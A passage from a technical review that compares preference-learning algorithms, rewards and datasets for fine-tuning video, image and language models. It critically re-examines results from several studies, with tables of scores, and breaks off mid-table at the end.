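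The ranking of the algorithms also depends on the judge. With AI feedback as the reward, human raters preferred DPO's videos overall, while Gemini and GPT-4o scored RWR's slightly higher. On held-out prompts, Gemini's highest score was 57.5% for RWR with HPSv2, compared with 55.0% for DPO with AI feedback. Human raters accepted 21.6% of that RWR model's videos and 28.1% of the DPO model's.

Furuta and colleagues justify using Gemini in place of human raters by comparing the average scores each gave to twelve models: the ten fine-tuned with a reward, the SFT model and the pretrained one. The correlation is 0.746, well above that of any metric. But much of it comes from the two models trained on Gemini's labels, which both Gemini and the human raters scored highest. Without those two, the correlation calculated from the published averages is only 0.38, which is not distinguishable from zero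 with just ten models.

Across the 160 prompts, the correlation between Gemini's and people's average ratings is 0.231. This is higher than for HPSv2 (0.163), PickScore (0.112), CLIP (0.011) or optical flow (−0.107). Gemini's labels may therefore be the best of the five rewards, but they are a poor guide to which prompts the generator handles well.

### Over-optimization and repeated rounds

DPO does better on new prompts, but a flawed reward can still make its results worse. As training with HPSv2 continued, the HPSv2 score rose while the share of videos that Gemini accepted fell significantly. The videos had darker frames but no better movement. HPSv2 rates the appearance of single images, so its score can rise even if the event described in the prompt never happens. Furuta and colleagues found the same problem with PickScore.

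They also ran a second round of training, in which the fine-tuned model generated new videos and Gemini labelled them. RWR's acceptance rate rose from 52.7% to 56.4% in the first round and 58.8% in the second. DPO's rose to 56.2% in the first round but only 56.3% in the second. They attribute this to noisy labels, because after one round both videos in a pair tend to be about equally good, while RWR can still learn from any video that passes.

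This reverses the algorithms' ranking on held-out prompts, so Furuta and colleagues suggest DPO when only a fixed dataset is available, and RWR when developers can run repeated rounds or care mainly about the training prompts. However, only Gemini scored the second round, and human raters had preferred DPO after the first. RWR's further gain may partly reflect closer agreement with Gemini's scoring.

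The reward and algorithm could not make up for a generator that lacked the required ability. Gemini judged that the open models CogVideoX-2B and Wan 2.1-1.3B completed these tasks in 10.8% of cases. Their videos were often attractive but nearly static. In preliminary experiments with open models, Furuta and colleagues saw no strong sign of improvement from fine-tuning, so they trained their own generator. If almost none of a model's outputs show the right movement, the scored dataset contains few examples to reinforce.

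### RWR and DPO on a second video generator

Liu et al. compared the same two algorithms on an internal research model at Kuaishou, the company behind the Kling video generator. They collected 182,000 comparisons of videos from 12 generators, with annotators separately judging visual quality, motion quality and the match to the prompt. A reward model trained on these judgements then relabelled the training videos, so SFT, RWR and DPO all had the same source of data and reward. Their RWR used exponential weights, which avoid the scaling problem described above.

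The next table shows how often the reward model preferred the fine-tuned generator's video to the pretrained generator's on one of three prompt sets. If fine-tuning had no effect, the rate would be 50%.

| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| RWR | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% |
| DPO, beta varies with noise level | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% |
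| DPO, constant beta | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% |

RWR did about as well as SFT, and DPO with a constant beta did much better than both. Most results on the other two prompt sets show the same pattern, though RWR had a higher motion score than DPO on prompts with complex meanings (78.9% vs. 71.4%). DPO's overall advantage over RWR thus appears in a second generator, with a different reward and a version of RWR closer to the theory.

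The table also shows a large difference between two versions of DPO. Deriving the loss for this kind of generator gives a beta that shrinks as the noise increases, which permits larger changes at high noise levels. Liu et al. found that this version produced visual artefacts and videos that matched their prompts less well. Keeping beta constant departs from the derivation, but it raised the score for matching the prompt by 40 points, twice the gain from replacing RWR with constant-beta DPO.

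These figures mainly show how well each method raises one reward model's score, because the same model provided the labels and evaluated the outputs. Differences are much smaller on VBench, an automated benchmark that does not use that model. The pretrained generator scored 83.2, RWR 82.3 and constant-beta DPO 83.4. Human raters compared the pretrained generator only with DPO, so their ratings do not show whether DPO is better than RWR.

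The source of the training videos may also have put RWR at a disadvantage. They came from the 12 generators in the comparison dataset, whereas Furuta and colleagues used videos from the model they were tuning. RWR trains the model to imitate the videos it is given, including the style and faults of other generators. DPO can cancel out features that the chosen and rejected videos share. But Liu et al. also found that too much DPO training seriously damaged video quality. They limited the damage with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

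### DPO and GRPO with five image rewards

In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested two algorithms with each of five rewards on the image generator Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro produces an image as a sequence of tokens, as a language model produces text, so it can compute likelihoods exactly. The results therefore do not depend on the approximations that diffusion models need.

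One experiment compared DPO with GRPO, using the same 5,600 prompts and similar amounts of computing time. For DPO, the starting model generated four images per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring images formed a preference pair. GRPO generated new groups of four images throughout training, so a difference in results could come from the loss or from the fresh samples.

The training prompts came from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark with detailed descriptions of several objects. Tong and colleagues tested the models on that benchmark and on GenEval, which has short prompts beginning "a photo of":

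| Reward | GRPO, T2I-CompBench | DPO, T2I-CompBench | GRPO, GenEval | DPO, GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned reward model | 53.1 | 55.1 | not reported | not reported |
| T2I-CompBench's own metrics | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

The starting model scored 38.6 on T2I-CompBench and 78.0 on GenEval. On prompts like those used in training, DPO and GRPO both improved the model greatly with every reward. DPO led GRPO by 5.0 points on average, while the best and worst rewards differed by 5.1 points for GRPO and 3.9 for DPO. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered about as much as the choice among the five rewards.

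On GenEval, GRPO scored 0.6 to 1.9 points higher than DPO. Changing the reward moved scores by up to 1.8 points for GRPO and 2.7 for DPO, so the reward had slightly more influence than the algorithm on unfamiliar prompts. The held-out video prompts showed the opposite pattern. Both studies show that the ranking of the algorithms can change between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. DPO generalized better than RWR in one study and worse than GRPO in the other, so neither study shows how well DPO generalizes in absolute terms.

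Tong and colleagues also tested three of the rewards without any training, by having each reward model pick the best of four images for every GenEval prompt. UnifiedReward scored 84.5, ImageReward 82.4 and HPS 82.1. The rewards ranked in the same order when used for fine-tuning with either algorithm. Developers might be able to use this test to rank rewards before training, although three rewards are too few to establish that. All three scores were higher than that of any fine-tuned model, but this method requires generating four images for each one kept.

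Adding more prompts of the same kind improved scores only slightly on T2I-CompBench, the original benchmark. With HPS as the reward, tripling the number of training prompts raised DPO's score from 53.9 to 54.3 and GRPO's from 50.5 to 51.1, while switching from GRPO to DPO on the original prompts added 3.4 points. On GenEval, the extra prompts raised DPO's score by 1.9 points but lowered GRPO's by 1.0. The T2I-CompBench results contradict the claim that data matters more than the algorithm, if "data" means a larger quantity of similar data.

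Repeating DPO with newly generated pairs gave scores of 55.1, 55.2 and 55.3 over three rounds. Most of the gain came in the first round, as in the video experiment, where DPO stalled after one round. GRPO's score rose more steadily over repeated rounds, from 50.5 to 51.5, but stayed below DPO's first-round score.

### Noisy and clean preference pairs

The studies so far either keep the outputs or prompts fixed or change their number. In *ViPO*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of preference pairs. They first used five reward models to score the images in Pick-a-Pic V2, a public dataset of nearly a million image pairs. All five models agreed on the better image in only 20.79% of pairs, compared with about 6% if each had chosen independently at random. One image may look better while the other matches the prompt more closely, and a single label per pair does not record this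 conflict.

Their method, Poly-DPO, adds one term to DPO's loss. Let p be the probability that the current policy's implicit rewards assign to the recorded choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p + \alpha\,(1-p)$$

Poly-DPO weights each pair by (1 − p)(1 + αp), where p is the probability the policy gives the recorded choice. Ordinary DPO is the case where α is 0, so the weight is 1 − p. DPO gives a pair with p at 10% 1.8 times the weight of a pair with p at 50%. With α at 8, the first pair gets only about 0.65 times the weight of the second. Training then concentrates on undecided pairs instead of those whose labels most strongly contradict what the policy has learned.

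This setting worked best on Pick-a-Pic V2. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, scored 42.3 on GenEval before training. Training on the same dataset raised its score to 43.0 with the DPO loss and 49.9 with the Poly-DPO loss. The difference between the losses was smaller for the larger SDXL generator, which improved from 55.6 to 58.0 with DPO and 60.3 with Poly-DPO.

Li and colleagues then built a dataset of one million image pairs from recent generators, balanced across five aspects of quality and labelled by vision-language models. On this dataset the best α was close to zero, the value at which Poly-DPO is the same as ordinary DPO, and nearby values worked about equally well. They conclude that good data makes a sophisticated algorithm unnecessary. AuxDPO showed a similar pattern on language models.

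Li and colleagues varied only one setting within the DPO family, so their result does not show that RWR or GRPO would equal DPO on the clean dataset. They also made an artificially easy dataset by pairing good images with losing images from other prompts, and a negative α worked best on it. The most suitable loss therefore depends on the kind of flaw in the data as well as the amount of noise.

The benefit of the new dataset is also hard to separate from the training procedure, because much of the improvement came from SFT on the chosen images, which stronger generators had made. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached about 54 on GenEval with the new dataset, 11 points more than with DPO on Pick-a-Pic V2, but SFT alone had already brought the score to 46. For the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SFT raised GenEval from 0.69 to 0.80 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the preference stage added only 0.03.

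SFT did not always help, however. With the generator FLUX.1-dev, it lowered text-rendering accuracy from 0.49 to 0.21. Preference training on the same dataset then raised it to 0.69, so the choice between imitation and preference learning still mattered with good data.

Li and colleagues also checked their automatic labels against human ratings. The vision-language model agreed with the majority of human raters on 81.2% of pairs, compared with 74.7% for the average individual rater. For motion quality in videos, its agreement fell to 55.0%, close to guessing, compared with 67.2% for people. Furuta and colleagues used Gemini to improve this same quality, although they asked it whether a task had been completed, not which of two movements looked better.

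### Losses and likelihood estimates

"The algorithm" in these experiments includes more than the loss formula. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, separated three components of online RL on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: the loss, the method of estimating an image's likelihood, and the procedure for generating images during training.

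The experiments compared two ways of estimating the likelihood of an image. One follows the path from noise to the finished image and adds up the log-probabilities of its steps. It requires storing the whole path and using a sampler that adds random noise at each step. The other discards the path and uses the denoising error on the finished image, as Diffusion-DPO does. It works with any sampler, including faster ones that add no random noise.

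The second estimate sped up training and improved peak performance across several losses. It had a much larger effect than the loss or the sampler. Removing PPO-style clipping barely changed final performance. The best combination raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours. FlowGRPO, an earlier method that uses the path, took 4.6 times as long to reach the same score.

That improvement may look large partly because the starting score was low. Li and colleagues measured a starting score of 0.69 for the same generator. Choi and colleagues probably got a lower score because they did not use classifier-free guidance, a common technique that makes images follow their prompts more closely but doubles the computation needed for sampling. Some of the gain may therefore be improvement that guidance would have provided without training. This does not affect the comparison of how quickly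 methods reach 0.95.

Lee and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in their work on reward score matching. Two of the methods they studied include a small extra network meant to correct errors in the estimated direction of higher reward. Its effect was negligible, and removing it did not hurt performance. The speedup in training came from their allocation of samples across noise levels.

Neither study compares the effect of the algorithm with that of the reward, because each keeps the reward fixed when comparing methods. They do help explain why the video results are so hard to predict from a shared objective. When denoising errors replace likelihoods, researchers must choose how much weight to give each noise level. The beta schedule that Liu et al. changed is one such choice, and changing it affected the match to the prompt more than switching from RWR to DPO did.

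## Experiments on language models that change the algorithm and keep the data

The effect of the algorithm is easier to isolate in language models than in video generators, because language models have exact likelihoods and some of their training runs take only minutes. Li compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using about 240 runs and roughly $700 of computing time. All runs used the same code, optimizer and learning rate. The training problems were the 7,473 from GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics dataset.

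### Eight algorithms at four model sizes

The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems for the starting model and six of the algorithms. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while lenient scoring looks for a number anywhere in the response. SGRPO is an online variant of GRPO.

| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
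|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | not reported |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run | not run |

SimPO has the lowest strict score of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the highest at 7 billion parameters. SFT is the best offline method at 1.5 billion and the worst at 7 billion. Li used LoRA for all the 7-billion-parameter models, but LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3 billion, so LoRA alone probably does not explain the change in ranking.

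At 7 billion parameters, SimPO beats DPO by only 2.0 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1 point because the number of test problems is limited. A software bug also made repeated runs of each offline method identical, so each score effectively comes from a single training run.

Lenient scoring changes the ranking at 7 billion parameters, putting DPO first and SimPO fourth of five, and narrows the spread from 9.4 points to 4.7. SimPO scores lower under the lenient rule than under the strict one, perhaps because some of its responses contain another number after the formatted answer. Formatting has an even larger effect at 3 billion, where the starting model scores 62.9% under the lenient rule and 10.7% under the strict one. SFT raises the strict score by about 8 points but lowers the lenient one by about 19, so whether training appears to help depends on the scoring rule.

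### Li's ranking of factors

Li ranks the factors by how much they change accuracy. Model size changes it by about 50 points, the choice between SFT and preference learning by 10, online instead of offline training by 9, and the loss function by 1. Most of the 50-point difference existed before any fine-tuning, when the 7-billion-parameter model scored 45 points more than the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

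SFT and the preference methods, whose results differ by 10 points, also trained on different data. SFT used GSM8K's own worked solutions, while DPO and the other preference methods used pairs of answers that the model had generated. This difference could also explain part of the reversal between model sizes. A larger model writes better answers, so its preference pairs may improve, while the worked solutions stay the same. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO leads DPO by 9 points and SFT by only 3.6, but its data differs too, because it learns from fresh samples.

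The figure of about 1 point for the loss is hard to reconcile with Li's own scores. It is close to the 1.2-point gap between DPO, IPO and KTO in the original runs at 1.5 billion parameters, but that gap grew to 3.2 points when Li fixed the software fault and repeated the runs. At 7 billion parameters, the three methods differ by 3.6 points, or 5.6 with SimPO included. The loss also mattered in online RL, where applying GRPO's loss to whole responses instead of individual tokens lowered accuracy by about 18 points at 1.5 billion parameters.

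At 1.5 billion parameters, the spread shrank from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.54 on the competition problems of MATH. Li concludes that the algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training, but training on GSM8K may simply have had little effect on other tasks. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model averaged within 0.3 points of the starting model. If no algorithm changes performance on a task, the results cannot show which algorithm is best for learning it. They also cannot show that data would have mattered more, because Li did not vary the training problems.

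### Twenty variants of DPO

Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 losses from the DPO family, including DPO itself, using five random seeds for each loss. With 19 comparisons against DPO, one variant could easily appear better by chance, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. No variant significantly beat DPO's average of 49.8%. The only significant difference was for SimPO, which scored 38.2%, 11.5 points worse than DPO.

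These results do not establish that the other variants are equivalent to DPO. ORPO, a loss that combines SFT with a preference term, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, and a variant with the same variability would have to beat DPO by about 6 points to pass the corrected significance threshold. Li states that the design can reliably detect differences of 1 point, but the standard error of the difference between two five-seed averages with that standard deviation is about 1.4 points. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical training losses on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in their test scores.

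SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li gave it a margin of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, the same beta as for DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which roughly followed the ranges in the original SimPO paper, used betas from 2 to 10. The same beta has a different effect in the two methods because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and DPO sums them. For 200-token responses, a beta of 2 on the average has the same effect as a beta of 0.01 on the sum.

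With Li's settings, the tokens of the chosen response would have to be, on average, about 150 times as likely as those of the rejected one to reach SimPO's margin. They would have to be only 1.6 times as likely with a beta of 2 and a margin of 1, one of the pairs of settings in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In that study, SimPO scored about 1 point lower than DPO on average, using the same data and starting model. Li argues that tuning each variant would probably not change the overall conclusion, but an 11.5-point deficit is not typical of SimPO at suitable settings.

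### Eight losses with separately tuned settings

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses, starting from the same SFT model and using the same preference pairs for each. They tuned each loss separately, generally trying at least six values of beta and up to four learning rates. The experiments took about 650 GPU-days, compared with about 10 for Li's.

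The table shows the best result for each loss on three kinds of task. For summaries of Reddit posts, the score is how often GPT-4o chose the model's summary over a reference summary. For chat, it is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The chat models are Llama models trained on UltraFeedback. For mathematics, the score is average accuracy on six benchmarks.

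| Loss | Summaries, 3B | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Mathematics, 14B | Best beta, chat 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 24.0% | none |
| DPO | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% | 0.003 |
| IPO | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% | 0.001 |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% | 1.0 |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% | 0.003 |
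| NCA | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% | 0.0003 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% | 0.1 |

On summaries, the scores run from 87% to 93%, and all but ASFT are within 2.4 points of each other. With 500 test posts, each score has a standard error of a little over 1 point, so the ranking of the top seven is unreliable. The losses also score nearly the same on the 3-billion-parameter chat model.

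With the 8-billion-parameter chat model, the eight losses fall into two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO average 27.7%, and the other four average 22.6%. Losses in the better group differ by at most 1.4 points, which is less than twice the standard error of a difference. All eight losses improved greatly over SFT, and the 5-point gap between the groups is just under a third of the best loss's gain.

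### Comparing two outputs or scoring each alone

The four losses in the better group are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs. The others are pointwise. They contain separate terms that raise the chosen output's score and lower the rejected one's. With s_w and s_l for the two scores, the general forms are

$$\text{pairwise: } \phi(s_w - s_l), \qquad \text{pointwise: } \psi_{+}(s_w) + \psi_{-}(s_l)$$

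ORPO and ASFT are a close comparison because they use the same score, the log-odds of an output, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its average probability per token. In the form that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested, their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta s_w - \beta s_l\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta s_w\right) - \log\sigma\left(-\beta s_l\right)$$

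On the 8-billion-parameter chat model, ORPO scored 7.4 points higher than ASFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise losses from two other kinds of score. In mathematics, the pairwise versions scored 2.4 and 0.9 points higher than the pointwise ones at 14 billion parameters, but only 0.2 and 0.3 points higher at 7 billion. Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than the kind of score it used, since they found no consistent difference between scores based on odds and scores based on a ratio to the reference model.

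Their proposed explanation involves prompt-specific bias, the average score that a model gives to all the answers to a prompt. Suppose that beta is 1 and that the chosen and rejected answers have scores of 3 and 2. ORPO's loss is then 0.31 and ASFT's is 2.18. If the model lowers both scores by 2.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, ORPO's loss stays the same, but ASFT's falls to 0.95 even though the model is no better at telling the two answers apart.

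A pointwise loss therefore rewards the model for adjusting the overall level of scores for each prompt. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, this uses capacity that the model could have used to correct pairs it still ranks wrongly. They expect this to make a difference mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard tasks even a pointwise loss cannot remove much of the bias.

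The researchers tested the explanation on neural networks with one hidden layer of one to eight units, using artificial data. When all prompts had the same average score, pairwise and pointwise losses were equally accurate. When they raised the scores for half the prompts, pairwise losses did better with three hidden units, and the gap disappeared with more than four. The pointwise losses also reduced the prompt-specific bias more, as the explanation predicts.

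The evidence from full-size language models is less direct. The 8-billion-parameter chat model kept more of the bias under pairwise losses, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter models were mixed. The researchers classified tasks as easy, intermediate or hard after seeing the scores, which made it easier to fit their explanation to the results. If the explanation is correct, the gap in chat performance should close again in a much larger model, but they tested no chat model larger than 8 billion parameters.

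The pairwise advantage has broader support. With Mistral 7B, a model from another family, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both chat benchmarks. If the grouping were irrelevant, a perfect separation in this direction would have a 1 in 70 chance of occurring. But the advantage does not hold on every test. On GSM8K, Cal-DPO, a pointwise loss, had the highest score at 14 billion parameters, with 87.6% to DPO's 87.3%.

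The amount of SFT data can also change how the algorithms rank. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied how much of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, they used for SFT before preference training. With 5% to 10% of it, the models reached at least 95% of their full-data performance. With only 3%, the pointwise method ASFT beat the pairwise methods ORPO and SimPO.

### Why published gains often vanish

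Many papers report that a new loss beats DPO, but these advantages tend to shrink when researchers tune all the methods equally. *SimPO* (2024) reported a lead of 3.6 to 4.8 points over the best competing method on AlpacaEval 2. In the 8-billion-parameter comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO was 0.8 points ahead of DPO and 0.6 behind ORPO. *PORT* (2024) tuned four methods separately on GSM8K, and DPO scored 58.9%, ahead of IPO (56.4%), ORPO (55.4%) and KTO (54.6%).

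One reason is that the best beta differs so much between losses. On the 8-billion-parameter chat model, the best values ranged from 0.0003 to 1.0, a factor of more than 3,000. ASFT and ORPO originally had no beta, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. On the summarization task, tuning beta raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, from about 44% to 87%, and ORPO's by 7.0 points. Comparing the original ASFT with a tuned DPO would have shown a gap of 47 points, of which only 4 remain after ASFT is tuned too.

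Differences in the training procedure can also distort comparisons between algorithms. ORPO's original recipe starts from a pretrained model and combines SFT and preference training in one stage. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with this recipe and 24.1% when SFT was done first, followed by training on the preference loss alone. DPO, which always follows a separate SFT stage, scored 23.4%. The original recipe would have made ORPO's loss look much worse than DPO's, although the two perform about equally well after the same SFT stage.

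Papers on new methods often run older methods with borrowed settings. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses the same beta for IPO as for DPO, 0.1, because the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. But in all six set-ups that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned, IPO's best beta was between a tenth and a half of DPO's. SimPO did not learn at all at its official learning rate in the *GAW-PO* experiments, so it ran at the rate used for most of the other methods. It is therefore unclear how much of the new method's advantage would remain if the older methods had better settings.

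SimPO is especially hard to compare fairly with other algorithms because it has two settings, a margin and a beta, that interact. *ξ-DPO* (2026) proposes a loss with a single setting that developers can calculate from the initial reward gaps, so they would not have to search for a good value.

Unequal tuning favours the new method even if nobody chooses bad settings for the old ones. Suppose two methods are identical and their scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as DPO's did in Li's sweep. The best of 20 runs with one method will then score, on average, about 1.9 points higher than the best of four with the other. That is more than the difference in score between any two pairwise losses on the 8-billion-parameter chat model.

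Methods that perform equally well at their best settings can differ in how well they perform at other settings. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compared DPO, a length-normalized version of DPO, and SimPO over a grid of settings. The best versions scored within 0.05 points of each other on average, but DPO's performance dropped sharply between its best setting and the top quarter of its settings, while the other two declined less. This robustness is an advantage for anyone who cannot search many settings, but a comparison of peak scores does not measure it.

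### Equal search budgets for 17 algorithms

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave 17 algorithms the same search budget of three values for each of three settings. They did more than 3,500 training runs on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless responses in conversation. For some of the methods, the table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the trained model's output higher than the SFT model's. Best-of-N cloning is a form of rejection sampling, and deep Q-networks learn to estimate the value of each action.

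| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, with new pairs during training | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

The spread on summaries is 40 points, compared with 5 in the experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues. The wider range of algorithms explains part of the difference. Deep Q-networks, for instance, come from research on video games and have little in common with DPO. But even SLiC and IPO, which earlier research placed in the same family as DPO, differ by 21 points. So an equal search budget does not make all algorithms perform alike.

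The hyperparameter search also does not guarantee that each algorithm reaches its best performance. For most methods, the best learning rate was the lowest one tried, so a lower rate might have worked better. Spangher and colleagues tried only 0, 0.5 and 1 for IPO's regularization weight, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best betas for IPO were between 0.001 and 0.05. The two parameters may not be defined in exactly the same way, but a search over three widely spaced values can easily miss a narrow optimum. IPO's drop from 69% on summaries to 51% on conversation might therefore be due as much to the limited search as to IPO's loss function.

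The win rates are also imprecise. Each comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3.5 points, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge is only 70% accurate. If a judge made random errors 30% of the time, no model could score above 70%. GRPO scored 75%, so the judge probably either made fewer errors in this comparison or made errors that systematically favoured GRPO.

This study supports a weaker conclusion about training on fixed data than the others do, because its version of DPO collects new preferences during training. DPO might not have ranked near the top without them. Still, the results show that the choice of algorithm can matter a great deal when some of the algorithms compared are poor, even with the same starting model, prompts and reward.

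### Settings within one algorithm

An algorithm's settings can matter more than whether it is used at all. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using a grid of learning rates and betas. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best model would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, equivalent to winning 73% of comparisons, but the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model.

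The best settings also changed with model size. When Mahadik and colleagues averaged all their benchmarks, the configuration that did best at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine shared configurations at 4 billion. Li's comparison across sizes kept the learning rate and beta constant, so a method could rise or fall in the ranking because those settings suit it better at one size than at another. However, Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so some of the differences in their rankings may be random.

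They also replaced the preference dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, with UltraFeedback and kept the same SFT model. At 0.6 billion parameters, the same configuration was best for both datasets. At 8 and 14 billion, the best configuration for the original dataset was the worst of the nine for UltraFeedback. In experiments that compare datasets at fixed settings, such as those of Djuhera and colleagues, one dataset may therefore appear better only because the settings suit it, as can also happen when comparing algorithms.

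## Experiments on language models that change data, reward and algorithm in one study

The most direct evidence comes from studies that change data, reward and algorithm on the same starting model and use the same tests throughout. Separate studies of datasets and algorithms use different models and benchmarks, so the sizes of their effects cannot be compared.

Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA designed their studies to compare the effects of data, reward and algorithm. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's report on a later family of chat models, describes similar tests run during the models' development. The table shows the largest difference each factor made while the others stayed the same. The figures are benchmark points for the Tulu models and percentage points of win rate for NVIDIA's Llama 3 models, so they are comparable only within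 a row.

| Model | Data | Reward | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2, 13B | 9.5 (14 datasets) | 1.2 (4 reward models) | 1.2 (DPO or PPO) |
| Llama 3, 8B | 3.2 (2 sets of prompts) | 21.3 (true judge or learned reward model) | 8.3 (5 offline losses) |
| Llama 3, 70B | not tested | 32.8 (true judge or learned reward model) | 12.8 (5 offline losses) |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 1.7 (14 mixtures) | 0.7 (5 labelling models) | 4.4 (4 algorithms) |

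Data had the largest effect on Tulu 2, the reward on the Llama 3 models, and the algorithm on Tulu 3. These rankings depend heavily on which options the researchers compared.

### Datasets, algorithms and reward models with Tulu 2

Ivison and colleagues started from Tulu 2 13B, an open chat model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. It averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Across the 14 datasets, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. About half of that range comes from the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 in one case and 58.1 in the other. Nine of the 14 datasets left the average within 1.3 points of the starting model's, so most changes of dataset made little difference.

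Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using the same preference pairs from each of five datasets, with at most 60,908 pairs per dataset. In each comparison, PPO's reward model was trained on that dataset, and its prompts also came from it.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
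| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

The datasets rank in the same order under both algorithms, with a range of 6.3 points under each. Because there are five datasets but only two algorithms, a fairer comparison uses the average difference between two datasets picked at random. That difference is 2.8 points, or 2.4 without Chatbot Arena, while PPO's average advantage over the other algorithm is 0.7. By this measure, data mattered about four times as much as the algorithm.

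PPO's advantage is statistically significant according to the paper, but it is small enough for implementation details to matter. Generating responses in larger batches made PPO training five times as fast but lowered the score by 0.6 points. The paper also reports a score of 61.7 for what it describes as the same PPO set-up that scored 62.2 on UltraFeedback, so scores may vary by about half a point between runs.

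PPO and DPO also differed more on some abilities than they did on average. PPO did better by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but worse by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3; on the other four datasets, it averaged 0.2 points behind DPO. PPO thus limited the damage from a harmful dataset, but its overall advantage was just as large on UltraFeedback, the best dataset.

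The reward models differed in size and training data, with some trained on UltraFeedback alone and others on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. Ivison and colleagues tested each one by having it pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model, and then used it for PPO. The best-of-16 averages cover fewer benchmarks than the PPO averages.

| Reward model | Best of 16 | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
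|---|---|---|---|
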